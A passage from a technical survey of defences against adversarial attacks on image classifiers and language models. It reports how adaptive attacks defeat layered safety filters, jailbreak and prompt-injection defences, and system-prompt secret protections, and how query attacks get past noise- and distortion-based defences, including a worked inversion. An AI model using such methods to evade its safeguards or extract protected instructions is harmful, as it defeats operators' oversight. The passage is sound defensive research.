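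The transfer tests are therefore the better evidence. At ε = 4/255, PGD examples made against one of four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers fooled another 5.8% of the time on average, compared with 2.8% for examples passed from one undefended classifier to others. Direct attacks on the robust classifiers succeeded only 14.2% to 42.0% of the time, so a fair share of the examples that worked also transferred, but most did not.

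The researchers attacked a fast diffusion purifier with PGD and EOT, then tested the resulting adversarial examples on eight other purifiers and on the bare classifier. Success averaged 80.4% and ranged from 58.0% to 96.2%, although the attack used no gradients from the eight purifiers. Ordinary PGD on the bare classifier had averaged 25.7%.

All these purifiers fed the same undefended classifier, which could by itself explain the high rate. According to the study, transfer would then be high whichever purifier the attacker used. But against DiffPure, examples made through the diffusion purifier succeeded 63.6% of the time, compared with 7.4% for those made through a simple blur. So the purifiers share something beyond the classifier, though the common classifier probably helps transfer too.

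The study's results are relevant to DRIFT, whose filters also sit in front of one frozen classifier. The study lists random switching between similar defences as a specific risk, because one altered image may defeat all of them. It proposes decoupling the gradients as one remedy, which DRIFT tries to do, but it tested neither DRIFT nor DIGN. The results give more reason to try decoupling, but they don't show that DRIFT achieves it.

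### A small average or a noisy one

Ye and colleagues give the best argument that disagreement can be real robustness. To a first approximation, the most that a single allowed change can raise the average loss is

ε · ‖E[g]‖₁

the limit on each pixel times the sum of the absolute values in the average gradient. If that average is close to zero, no small change does much harm, however much computation the attacker has.

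But, as with BaRT, a low cosine doesn't show that the average is small. If μ is the average gradient and V the variance around it, the cosine between two draws is roughly

‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + V)

Suppose an undefended model has a gradient of length 1. One defence cuts the average gradient to 0.03 but keeps the typical length of a single gradient at 1. Another leaves the average at 1 and adds noise of length 32. Under either defence, two sampled gradients have a cosine of about 0.001. The first defence has removed most of the shared direction, while the second has only added noise, which an attacker can remove by averaging many gradients. The length of the average gradient would distinguish the two cases, but Ye and colleagues report only cosines.

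The average gradient at the original image, even if very small, describes the average loss only near that image. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 smooths the average loss over distances of about 0.1 in any one direction, but an attack at ε = 8/255 can move a CIFAR-10 image a Euclidean distance of 1.74. The average gradient can grow and change direction over that distance.

Ye and colleagues also point out that two quite different attacks gave almost the same result as AutoAttack. Square, a query attack, left 75.69% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and an attack that optimised with the noise switched off left 75.81%. This agreement is less reassuring than it would be if the attacks had unrelated weaknesses, because both had poor information about the defence. Square evaluated each change using an average of only 20 noisy outputs, and the noise-free attack used the identity in place of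 the gradient of the 50-pass filter.

The paper's own test without noise or the filter shows the effect of the training more clearly. The adapted network still classified 81.90% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was 37.38%, almost ten points below the original network's. The adapters had made the network itself easier to attack, so the defence's gain depends on the noise and the filter at test time.

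## Filters that must all be passed, in image classifiers and language models

Some defences run every component on every input and accept the input only if every component accepts it. Companies often protect language models this way, with a filter on the user's request, a model trained to refuse, and a filter on the model's reply. A single input must get past all of these layers, whereas an attack on a defence that picks one component at random only has to fool the one picked.

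### The multiplication argument

Three mediocre filters can together make a very good defence if their misses are independent. If each filter misses 10% of attacks, all three miss only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of them.

The calculation depends on independence. For two layers that see the same input, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact share of attacks that both miss:

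p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. For two filters that each miss 10%, the probability that both miss is 1% when ρ = 0, 5.5% when ρ = 0.5, and 10% when ρ = 1, where the second filter adds nothing.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how far real filters depart from independence. The filters were gates that check each action an AI agent proposes, such as deleting a database, before it runs. The test included 560 actions that a gate should block. A set of 174 text-matching rules missed 13.4% of them, and a language model acting as judge missed 10.5%. Both missed 1.3% of the actions, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. But for two judges that each missed 10.5%, the overlap was 5.2%, almost five times the expected 1.1%. By the formula above, the correlation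 between the two judges' misses was about 0.43.

A layer's own miss rate was also a poor guide to what it added. An extra pack of rules lowered the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% when human review counted as a miss, but it caught nothing that any group of three judges had let through. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of the actions on its own but caught a few that the judges had missed.

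Yang used a fixed collection of actions and no attacker who adapted to the gates. A miss rate measures how often attacks from such a collection get through, but an attacker who searches for a successful input doesn't draw from that collection. Suppose there are a million ways to phrase a request and each of three filters misses 100,000 of them. If the misses are independent, about 1,000 phrasings get past all three, so there is almost certainly a successful input, and the attacker needs only one.

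A searching attacker can succeed only with an input that all three filters miss. If no such input exists, the defence has hardness of the first kind and every search must fail. Otherwise, the defence can only delay the attacker, and the product of the miss rates determines how long blind guessing would take. If each try has a 0.1% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 1,000 independent tries is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%. The tries must be different inputs because fixed filters, unlike the random defences described earlier, always return the same result for the same input.

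An attacker who can tell which filter stopped an attempt may succeed much faster. If changes that get past one filter don't undo progress against the others, three filters that each take ten tries on average take about 30 tries in total instead of 1,000. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite a 2026 attack that defeated a language-model pipeline by breaking its stages in sequence.

### Three combined defences for images

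He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, asked whether several weak defences add up to a strong one. They attacked three combinations, with full knowledge of each:

- Feature squeezing simplifies an image in two ways, by reducing the number of colour levels and by replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. It classifies the original and both simplified versions, and raises an alarm if the predictions differ too much.
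- Specialists+1 has one general classifier and many specialists that each recognise only some of the classes. It is most confident when the general classifier and all the relevant specialists agree.
- The last combination joins three detectors that other researchers had designed separately. It rejects an image if any of the three raises an alarm.

The attack minimises a single quantity,

‖x′ − x‖² + c · J(x′)

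where x′ is the altered image and ‖x′ − x‖ is the Euclidean length of the change. J is a penalty that falls as the model moves towards a wrong answer, and c sets the balance between the two terms. To attack a combination, He and colleagues built all of its components into the penalty.

For the specialists, the researchers added up the penalties of the general classifier and of every specialist that recognises the target class. For feature squeezing, they gave equal weight to the gradients of the original and smoothed versions of the image. Reducing the colour levels leaves no useful gradient, for the same reason as the staircase function, so they left that version out of the gradient calculation and kept only the images that passed the full check.

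The attack on the three detectors treated the alarm as one more class. A detector raises an alarm when its score is above zero, and D is the largest of the three scores. If F is the classifier's highest class score, the alarm class scores (D + 1) · F. With F = 10 and D = 0.2, the alarm class scores 12 and wins. With D = −0.2, it scores 8 and the image passes. An attack that makes an ordinary wrong class win therefore gets past all three detectors.

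The table shows the average size of the change that the attacks needed. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits.

| Combination and data | No defence | Strongest component alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing, MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing, CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.601 |
| Specialists+1, MNIST | 1.38 | not reported | 2.50 |
| Three detectors, CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | not reported | 0.18 |

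The attacks on feature squeezing and the specialists succeeded on every image. Attacking any of the three combinations took larger changes than attacking an undefended model, so the combinations added some hardness of the first kind, but too little to matter. Against the three detectors, the change grew by about 60% and remained invisible. Its length was 0.18, about a tenth of the length allowed on a CIFAR-10 image at ε = 8/255.

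The reported 0.945 for reduced colours alone on CIFAR-10 is probably too high, which makes feature squeezing look weaker than one of its own components. An adversarial image that passes the combined check gets nearly the same prediction with and without the reduced colours, so it will usually fool the reduced-colour classifier too. The smallest change that beats that classifier should therefore be no more than about 0.6. The attack on reduced colours probably missed it because it had no gradient through the reduction and relied on finding suitable images by chance. All the sizes in the table are upper bounds on what an attacker needs.

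He and his colleagues also tested how often images made to fool one detector also fooled the others. Two of the detectors are trained networks, and the third measures how typical the classifier's internal signals look. Images made against either trained detector fooled the third at least 92% of the time, so the third added little to the other two. Images made against the third fooled the trained detectors only 18% and 21% of the time. Between the two trained detectors, the rates were 43% and 51%.

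He et al. suggest that the combination was weak because adversarial examples transferred between its components. But a joint search doesn't need high transfer to succeed, as the ARC attack on the DVERGE ensemble showed.

### Searching through text

Gradient search works poorly on text partly because a prompt is made of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. An attacker can't change a token slightly, as they can a pixel. Changing one word may also change the reply unpredictably. Nasr and colleagues mention a well-known gradient attack that takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise 20 tokens. Feedback is also sparse, because an attacker often learns from a refusal only that the attempt failed, not how close it came.

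These obstacles slow the search without removing successful inputs. There may well be more successful inputs for text than for images, because text attackers have no limit ε on the size of their changes and can write anything that still serves the goal.

In work presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get content that the model should refuse to give. In a prompt injection, someone else hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as an email. For each defence, the team chose the methods that seemed most likely to work from among gradient methods, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search guided by a language model, and human testing. They ran the automated attacks themselves and recruited more than 500 people for an online competition.

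| Type of defence | Defences | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | above 95% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filter model | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% |
| Separate filter model | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden test of the input | MELON | 95% |
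| Hidden test of the input | Data Sentinel | bypassed in every case |

The near-zero attack success rates in most of the original evaluations came from fixed collections of known attacks or general-purpose searches not adapted to the defence. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, for example, let through as little as 1% of a standard set of injections. On a selected group of tasks, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, and the human testers collectively succeeded every time.

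The filter results bear most directly on layering because these defences already had two layers. Each attack had to get past the filter and also make the model behind it follow the injected instruction. The automated search received the filter's confidence score, which is more feedback than many real attackers would have, but the human testers also got past every filter. Many successful injections looked like ordinary office text, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also have blocked a lot of harmless material.

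Nasr and colleagues conclude that stacking more detectors doesn't solve the problem, and say that their attacks still worked against several detectors combined. They tested most defences separately, though, and give no success rates for larger stacks.

### Stacks attacked as a whole

Alotaibi and Ahmed report such figures. They placed seven existing safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small language model that refuses relatively few requests. They then attacked this system themselves, using an evolutionary search that took the safeguards into account to try to obtain 100 kinds of harmful content.

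Without any safeguard, the search succeeded 74% of the time. One layer, a separate language model that checks both requests and replies, reduced this to 3%. Five of the other six layers made no clear difference. One of these five, a filter that flags improbable text, blocked every prompt that ended in optimised gibberish but none of the fluent prompts the search produced.

Because the guard model provided almost all of the protection, Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked a stack of the other six defences. The first row of the table is the product of the six separate success rates, and the other rows are Alotaibi and Ahmed's measurements.

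| Six layers without the guard model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Product of the six separate rates | 14% |
| Requests on which all six separate attacks succeeded | 47% |
| Attack on the assembled stack | 57% |
| Attack on the best single layer | 65% |

The stack was somewhat better than its best layer, but much worse than multiplying the layers' attack success rates would predict. More requests also succeeded against the stack than succeeded against every layer separately. Chance probably explains part of that difference, because the search is random. Two runs against the undefended model succeeded on somewhat different requests, with a correlation of 0.62, so requiring six separate runs all to succeed would lower the count even if the safeguards did nothing.

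Alotaibi and Ahmed trace much of the overlap to the requests, since some harmful content is easy to get out of the underlying model whichever safeguard surrounds it. The requests that succeeded against two different safeguards matched no more closely than those that succeeded in two attacks on the bare model. Similar failures therefore don't by themselves show that two safeguards share a flaw, but the attacker benefits from the overlap whatever its cause.

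None of the four pairs of defences that Alotaibi and Ahmed assembled was harder to attack than the stronger defence in the pair. All seven defences together let through 2% of attacks, too close to the guard model's 3% to count as an improvement. They also refused 83% of harmless requests, compared with 26% for the guard model and 8% for the undefended model.

Even the guard model was weaker than it first seemed. A second attack, in which a language model rewrote its own prompts, succeeded against the guard 19% of the time with about a thirtieth of the search budget.

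A layer that works differently from the others can add more protection. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) tested a defence that changes the prompt by marking the user's message as data and adding a safety reminder, then has the same model review its reply in a separate context. They ran the attack themselves, using another small language model that made up to ten attempts at each of 300 harmful requests. The table gives the share of requests on which the attack succeeded.

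| Defence | Qwen, fixed prompt | Qwen, ten attempts | Llama, fixed prompt | Llama, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Reminder only | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Marking only | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| All layers | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

The layered defence did best on both models, although on Llama its lead over the reminder under adaptive attack was too small to be conclusive. Most of the improvement came from checking the reply. With fixed prompts on Qwen, the two input layers together gave 18.3%, barely better than marking alone, and adding the reply check lowered this to 9.7%.

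Bayoumi and colleagues explain that both input layers rely on the model obeying an added instruction, so they tend to fail together. Of the requests that defeated marking on Qwen under adaptive attack, 73% also defeated the reminder. The reminder failed on 60.3% of all requests, so the connection is weaker than the 73% alone suggests.

Repeated attempts can be correlated too, which helps the defender. Ten independent attempts on Qwen, each with a 9.7% chance of success, would have succeeded on about 64% of requests. The actual figure was 45.0%, probably because some requests stay hard however often the attacker tries.

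On a test designed to provoke mistaken refusals, the defence also raised the share of harmless requests refused from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama. The input layers caused most of these refusals, so the check on the reply gave more protection with fewer mistaken refusals.

### Leaks over many rounds

Layers can also limit how much damage a successful attack does. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, put three secrets in a model's instructions and had an attacking model try to extract them. They ran more than 20,000 attacks themselves, across nine configurations. Most of the team works for Swept AI, a company that sells this kind of testing. Both the attacker and the defender were Gemini 2.5 Pro with its built-in safety filters off. The attacker made ten attempts per round, for up to 500 rounds, and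 learned from the replies.

Every defence that relied on a single layer without an output filter eventually failed. The sandwich defence, which repeats the security rules before and after the rest of the instructions, had a leak rate of 0.4% over 25 rounds, and the worst leak had a severity of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. By round 277, the leak rate was 3.8% and the worst severity was 0.95. The attacker usually found almost nothing for a long time and then obtained the secrets in a single round, so a short test could easily miss the weakness.

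Combining all the layers except the output filter worked better. Of 5,000 attacks, 23 caused a leak, and the worst severity was 0.10, compared with at least 0.9 for each of those layers alone. A reply scored 0.30 for each secret it contained, so no secret got out word for word. This is good evidence that layers can reduce the severity of a leak, but it comes from one long campaign against one model. The other defences failed suddenly, so a serious leak could still happen after 500 rounds without one.

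The output filter blocks any reply that contains pieces of the secret instructions. Nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks against it. Half of these attacks faced the filter alone and half faced it with all the other layers, so the other layers weren't needed for this result.

But the result follows almost automatically from how the team measured leaks. Like the filter, their scoring looked for exact pieces of the instructions, so a reply that revealed a secret in reworded or encoded form would have passed the filter and counted as no leak. The attacker used the same score to improve its attempts, so it had little reason to look for such replies. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that exact matching misses these leaks. The test supports only the claim that the filter reliably stops secrets from appearing word for word.

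*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark from the ICML machine-learning conference, also shows the value of extra rounds. It has 21 scenarios, such as keeping a password secret or judging a paper whose author has inserted forged review scores. The researchers used three language models as both attackers and defenders. The attacker kept a memory of earlier rounds, while the defender started afresh each time.

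Attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time in the first round, depending on the defender, and 7.9% to 16.8% within 15 rounds. The conference abstract gives the final figures as 8.3% to 19.0%. The success rate was still rising when the tests ended. The tests used models without added filters, so they measure the effect of repeated attempts and provide little evidence about layered defences.

In three scenarios, attackers that remembered their earlier attempts and the replies succeeded in 13 of 36 trials, while attackers given the same number of attempts but no memory of them succeeded in none. Bayoumi and colleagues, by contrast, found on a sample of 100 requests that hiding the replies from the attacker reduced its successes against their layered defence only from 48 to 41. The two results may be compatible, because the attacker in the second study still knew that its earlier attempts had failed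 and could deliberately try something different.

Jain and colleagues also tested adding to the defender's instructions that the model should trust the main task over later text that contradicted it. Across six scenarios, this lowered successful attacks from 110 to 70 out of 270. In the scenario with forged review scores, successes fell from 13 of 45 to none, but in the password scenario they stayed at 18 of 45. The addition helped against false claims of authority but not with another kind of weakness, which an attacker could exploit instead.

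### Rules outside the model

A learned filter is a neural network, so an attacker can look for text that changes its output. A fixed rule in ordinary program code always gives the same result for the same text and cannot make an exception in response to an argument. This difference is one reason Yang's text-matching rules and language-model judges failed on different actions.

Fixed rules can still fail, however. Yang notes that an attacker who knows the text-matching rules can write an action that none of them matches. Even without such an attacker, the rules missed 52.9% of harmful actions in a collection from areas they did not target. Deep and colleagues screened incoming messages with fixed patterns backed by a language-model classifier, and this was the first of their defences to fail in the long test, after 39 rounds. No list of patterns can cover all the ways to phrase an attack.

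The output filter has an easier task, because it compares replies with a short list of known secrets. Its designers can therefore state exactly what it stops. A more persuasive request doesn't help an attacker if the reply still contains a listed string, but the filter offers no protection if the reply gives the secret in another form.

A stronger kind of rule does not depend on an input's wording. In *Composable Trust for Language Models*, Shkolnikov (2026) assigns each input a level of trust based on its source. The operator's instructions rank highest, followed by the user's request, retrieved documents and web pages. When the system combines inputs, the result takes the lowest level among them. A program outside the model, which Shkolnikov calls the monitor, chooses the task from the highest-ranking instruction and permits an action only if the inputs that control the action are trusted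 enough.

The monitor uses only these levels, so the cases are few enough to check them all. Shkolnikov checked 8,729 combinations of inputs and found none in which an untrusted input could change the task or cause an action. A further argument extends the result to any number of inputs. The proof assumes that the operator labels each source correctly and that nobody has tampered with the monitor or the code that carries out actions, and under those assumptions this is hardness of the first kind.

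The proof doesn't cover the text of the model's answer. To protect that text, Shkolnikov added two layers that do depend on the model. One rewrites untrusted text as plain statements of fact, and the other labels each piece of text with its level of trust. On a fixed set of attacks, the share of injected instructions the model resisted rose from 27% to 94%. In a small preliminary test, rewriting alone stopped every injected command of one type, so that test could not show whether the labels added anything.

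Shkolnikov, an independent researcher, also ran the adaptive attacks on the system, using a different and slightly larger language model than the one under attack. The text defence resisted 87% of attacks both when the attacker knew how it worked and when the attacker saw only its outputs. Each figure comes from just 30 scenarios with a budget of ten, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 95%. Shkolnikov says that withstanding its own designer's attacks is only a minimum standard for a defence, and invites others to attack this one.

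As the proof requires, none of these attacks caused an unauthorised action. The successful ones changed the form of the answer or the task the model performed, for example by making it produce a translation instead of a summary. The monitor can't prevent this, and it offers no protection if a person acts on a manipulated answer.

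## Attackers who see only the output

Someone who attacks a commercial image classifier usually can't see its weights. They can only send an image and read the answer, which is often a list of classes with a score for each. A query attack uses only these answers. The operator can count the queries, charge for them or limit them. A defender can therefore measure directly how much harder a defence makes the search, by comparing the number of queries the best known attack needs with and without it.

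### Estimating a direction from scores

Most of these attacks track the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The model makes a mistake once the margin drops below zero. If S(x) is the margin for input x, two queries give an estimate of how it changes along a direction u:

slope along u ≈ ( S(x + h·u) − S(x) ) / h

The number h is a small step, and the method is called a finite difference. The score of the two-pixel classifier from the first section, 2x₁ − x₂, can serve as its margin. At (0.5, 0.7), the score is 0.3. Raising the first pixel by 0.01 gives 0.32, so the slope is 2. Raising the second pixel by 0.01 instead gives 0.29, so the slope is −1. The attacker now has the whole gradient from three queries and can run PGD.

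This doesn't scale well, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so estimating a single gradient would take 3,073 queries. Practical attacks change all the pixels at once along a few dozen random directions, multiply each direction by its slope and average the results. That gives a rough gradient with far fewer queries.

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses no gradients. It changes a randomly placed square patch of the image by about as much as the limit allows, then queries the model. It keeps the change if the model's margin in favour of the correct class has fallen and discards it otherwise. The squares get smaller as the search goes on. Because the attack only compares margins, a flat or broken gradient doesn't stop it.

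It is also fast. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, ran it on an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier at ε = 8/255. Accuracy fell from 94.78% to 39.38% after 100 queries per image and to 0.09% after 2,500.

### Noise in the scores

Both kinds of attack depend on small differences between scores, which a defender can hide with noise. Suppose a useful square lowers the margin by 0.002, and the defence adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each margin it reveals. The noise in the difference between two revealed margins then has a standard deviation of about 0.014, seven times the drop the attacker is trying to detect. The attacker judges the square correctly 56% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

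The attacker can send each candidate k times and average the answers, which raises the share of correct judgements to 76% for k = 25 and 92% for k = 100. But with k = 100, a search through 100 candidates takes 10,000 queries instead of 100. A white-box attacker who averages over random draws needs a similar multiple of computing time but can run the computation privately, whereas the output-only attacker's queries all pass through the defender's server.

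Noise affects finite differences more, because the attacker divides it by h. With h = 0.01, the same noise in the two-pixel example makes the slope uncertain by about 1.4, which is as large as the slopes. Raising h to 0.1 reduces this error to 0.14, but a longer step adds error of its own when the loss is curved.

In *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization*, Khan, Khan and colleagues (2019) reported an early test of this defence. They added Gaussian noise to the class probabilities and attacked 100 ImageNet photographs with a finite-difference method. The attack succeeded every time without noise, 73% of the time with a standard deviation of 0.01, and 2% with 0.1. Noise that strong can also change the answer for ordinary users. If the top two classes have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, it reverses their order about 8% of the time.

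In a separate test with another finite-difference attack, doubling the number of steps did not help the attacker, and neither did averaging 10, 50 or 100 answers. An attacker with access to the gradients, however, succeeded by averaging only a small number of answers, so the noise had not removed the adversarial examples. Averaging 100 answers reduces noise only tenfold, while dividing by a very small finite-difference step h can magnify it a thousandfold, so a larger h was the obvious next thing to try.

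### Unifying Gradients

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Gradients to Improve Real-World Robustness for Deep Networks*, tried to give the attacker a poor direction instead of a noisy one. They relied on earlier findings that a universal perturbation, a single change meant to fool a model on many images, is weaker than a change made for one image. Their defence multiplies the signals just before the network's last layer by factors close to 1. For each batch of images, it starts from random factors and adjusts them in one step to make the images' gradients more alike. Attacks on different images then tend to find the same weak change.

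The defended CIFAR-10 model kept its ordinary accuracy of 94.26% on unattacked images. The Square attack reduced its accuracy to 81.90% after 100 queries and 77.80% after 2,500, compared with 79.15% and 67.34% for an adversarially trained model. Under a finite-difference attack with 2,500 queries, the adversarially trained model did better, with 79.49% accuracy compared with 67.88% for the defended model.

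Wu and colleagues assumed that the attacker doesn't know which defence is in place, so their adaptive tests were mild. When the attack used larger squares, accuracy after 2,500 queries fell from 77.80% to 70.11%. They didn't test averaging over repeated answers, although these answers differ because the starting factors are random.

The defence also depends on which images share a batch. When each test image came with only ten training images, accuracy after 100 queries was 72.24% instead of 81.90%. An attacker who could fill a batch with near-copies of one image might do even better. The gradients of near-copies are already alike, so unifying them should barely change the direction of that image's gradient.

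### Random Logit Scaling

*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, July 2026) also uses noise but never changes the predicted class. The defence multiplies all the logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, by one positive random factor m. It draws a new m for every query, for example between 0.5 and 10.

If a model has two classes whose logits differ by 2, their probabilities differ by 0.76. The attacker sees a difference of 0.46 when m = 0.5 and almost exactly 1 when m = 10. A useful change that lowers the logit difference to 1.9 would lower the true probability difference only from 0.76 to 0.74, which is far less than the changes caused by m.

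An ordinary search can also get stuck. If the attacker draws m = 0.5, the search records 0.46 as the score to beat. The better candidate, with a logit difference of 1.9, beats that score only if its m is below about 0.53, which has a probability of about 0.3%.

Dashtbani and colleagues allowed 10,000 queries per image at ε = 0.05, a looser limit than the usual 8/255. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, the Square attack succeeded on every image without the defence, on 59.85% with factors up to 10, and on 43.05% with factors up to 1,000. They then let the attacker average k answers for each candidate:

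| Answers averaged (k) | Success, m from 0.5 to 10 | Success, m from 0.5 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.48% | 36.34% |
| 5 | 50.50% | 41.22% |
| 10 | 55.48% | 42.53% |
| 25 | 62.45% | 75.73% |
| 50 | 72.20% | 70.13% |
| 100 | 74.07% | 73.24% |

The first three rows come from a test on 2,000 images and the others from a test on 1,000. With the narrower range, successful attacks took an average of 5,164 queries at k = 10 but 974 at k = 25, so the two tests probably differed in other settings too. At k = 100, a budget of 10,000 queries allows only 100 candidates, which may be why the success rate stopped rising.

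With the defence at k = 100, successful attacks took about 2,200 queries on average, 19 times the roughly 115 needed without it, and attacks failed on about a quarter of the images. This is a real obstacle for an attacker who can make only a small number of queries.

Without averaging, the attack's success rate rose by only about two percentage points between 5,000 and 10,000 queries. Dashtbani and colleagues take this as a sign that the defence is robust and doesn't just delay the attack. But the success rate would also level off if the search were stuck, and averaging raised it well above the level it had reached without averaging.

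An attacker may not need to average. The same m multiplies every difference between logits, so it cancels when the attacker divides one difference by another. If the logits are 5, 3 and 1, the top class leads the second by 2 and the third by 4, and the ratio is 0.5 whatever m is. If the first lead shrinks to 1.9 and the other stays at 4, the ratio falls to 0.475, and it reaches zero when the top two classes tie. The attacker can measure it with one query. Dashtbani and colleagues assume that the service returns the scaled logits, so rounded probabilities wouldn't distort the ratio. They didn't test an attack guided by such a ratio, so the 19-fold increase may not hold against one.

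### Fixed distortions and PendulumAttack

Averaging works only against the part of an answer that varies. An attacker who averages k answers to the same query gets

true margin + fixed distortion + noise/√k

Suppose a change lowers the true margin by 0.002 but raises the distortion by 0.003. The attacker sees the margin rise by 0.001. Because the distortion is fixed, repeating the query a million times would give the same result, so the attacker has to work out the distortion's shape to get past it.

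Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), by Chen and colleagues, is a defence of this kind. It divides the possible margins into intervals and reverses the slope inside each one. In the simplest version, with intervals of length 6, a true margin of 5 appears as 1 and a true margin of 1 appears as 5. An attacker who approaches the boundary therefore sees the margin grow and turns back. With AAA, the CIFAR-10 model that had dropped to 0.09% accuracy kept 80.59% after 2,500 Square queries.

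An attacker who searches for higher margins instead gets around much of this protection. With only 100 queries, the reversed search lowered accuracy from 81.36% to 57.31%. Chen and colleagues responded with a second version, AAA-sine, in which the displayed margin rises and falls in a wave. It kept at least 76% accuracy against searches in either direction, but they tested it with only 100 queries.

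PendulumAttack, which Dashtbani and colleagues designed for AAA-sine, searches for lower margins until k attempts in a row fail, then for higher ones until k more in a row fail, and keeps alternating. The Square attack succeeded on 45.80% of images by itself and on 81.42% with PendulumAttack added at k = 10. Successful attacks took 2,946 queries on average instead of 115, so AAA-sine still made the search much longer.

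Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, found the same weakness independently. On an ImageNet classifier with a budget of 2,500 queries, reversing direction lowered accuracy from 61.7% to 41.5% for AAA-sine and from 79.9% to 17.5% for the simpler version.

Their own defence breaks each interval into many short pieces that alternate between two lines, one rising and one falling, so neither direction of search is reliable for long. With this defence, the same classifier kept 76.4% accuracy under the ordinary attack and 77.7% under the reversing one. Their best attack, which sometimes accepted a worse score to escape traps, lowered accuracy to 66.3%.

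Fu and colleagues argue that the attacker cannot tell which of the two lines produced an answer. But an attacker who knows the formula can. With the settings they used, every displayed margin between 0 and 1.8 comes from the falling line and every one between 1.8 and 6 from the rising line:

- Below 1.8, the true margin is (1.8 − displayed) / 0.3.
- Above 1.8, it is (displayed − 1.8) / 0.7.

A true margin of 2 appears as either 1.2 or 3.2, and both convert back to 2. The same calculation works in every other interval, so the attacker can recover the true margin without extra queries and run the ordinary attack. None of the four attacks that Fu and colleagues tested does this. The simpler version of AAA is just as easy to reverse, apart from small adjustments to the confidence scores. A defence that works only until the attacker learns two constants comes close to security through obscurity.

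### The gradient-confusion defence

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, October 2026) describes a defence whose distortion is harder to reverse because it depends on the model's own derivatives. For each query, the defence computes how the logits respond to the input, then searches for new probabilities that would lead an attacker to infer a gradient pointing away from the true one. It doesn't change the predicted class, and it gives the same answer when a query is repeated. It adds about 15% to the running time.

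When limited to 1,000 queries, the Square attack succeeded on 99.38% of CIFAR-10 images without a defence and 30.71% with the defence. It succeeded on 43.41% against AAA-sine and 47.31% against Random Logit Scaling. On an ImageNet vision transformer, the defence lowered the attack's success rate from 97.90% to 33.83%.

Javeri and colleagues also ran two adaptive attacks on the transformer, and both did worse than the ordinary attack. Averaging ten answers per candidate succeeded 24.04% of the time, and PendulumAttack 30.12%. Averaging ten copies of a fixed answer adds no information, so the attacker wasted nine-tenths of the budget and could try only 100 candidates. PendulumAttack suits a distortion that reverses the slope in regular intervals, which this defence's distortion doesn't do. Neither result shows how the defence would fare against an attack designed for it.

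The comparison with Random Logit Scaling is also closer than it first appears. Javeri and colleagues compare the better of the two adaptive attacks on each defence, which gives 30.12% for their defence and 36.19% for Random Logit Scaling. Including the ordinary attack raises the figure for their defence to 33.83%. On 1,000 images, the remaining gap could easily be due to chance.

The measured angles don't fully explain why the defence works. It is meant to push the angle between the gradient the attacker infers and the true gradient above 90°, so that following the inferred gradient leads away from an error. But for ten ImageNet photographs, the average angle ranged from 24.5° to 84.4°, with many near 50°, and on CIFAR-10 it was between 25° and 28°. A short step 50° off the true gradient still makes 64% of the progress of a perfect step, and one 27° off makes 89%. Angles of this size should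 slow the attacker somewhat, but they shouldn't cut the success rate from 99% to 31%.

The successful CIFAR-10 attacks took only 11 queries on average, so the search seems either to succeed almost at once or to get stuck. The displayed probabilities may jump between similar images because the defence solves a new optimisation problem for each query. If so, restarting the search or occasionally accepting a worse score might help it get unstuck.

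An attacker could also try to learn the distortion by training several models of their own, putting the same defence around them, and fitting a correction that turns distorted scores back into true ones. It is unknown whether such a correction would work on the target model.

Honest users receive the distorted scores too. On ImageNet, the absolute changes in the class probabilities added up to 0.58 on average, compared with 0.33 for Random Logit Scaling. The 0.58 exceeds the limit of 0.5 that Javeri and colleagues set for the optimisation, presumably because they rescale the probabilities afterwards.

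### Attacks that ignore the scores

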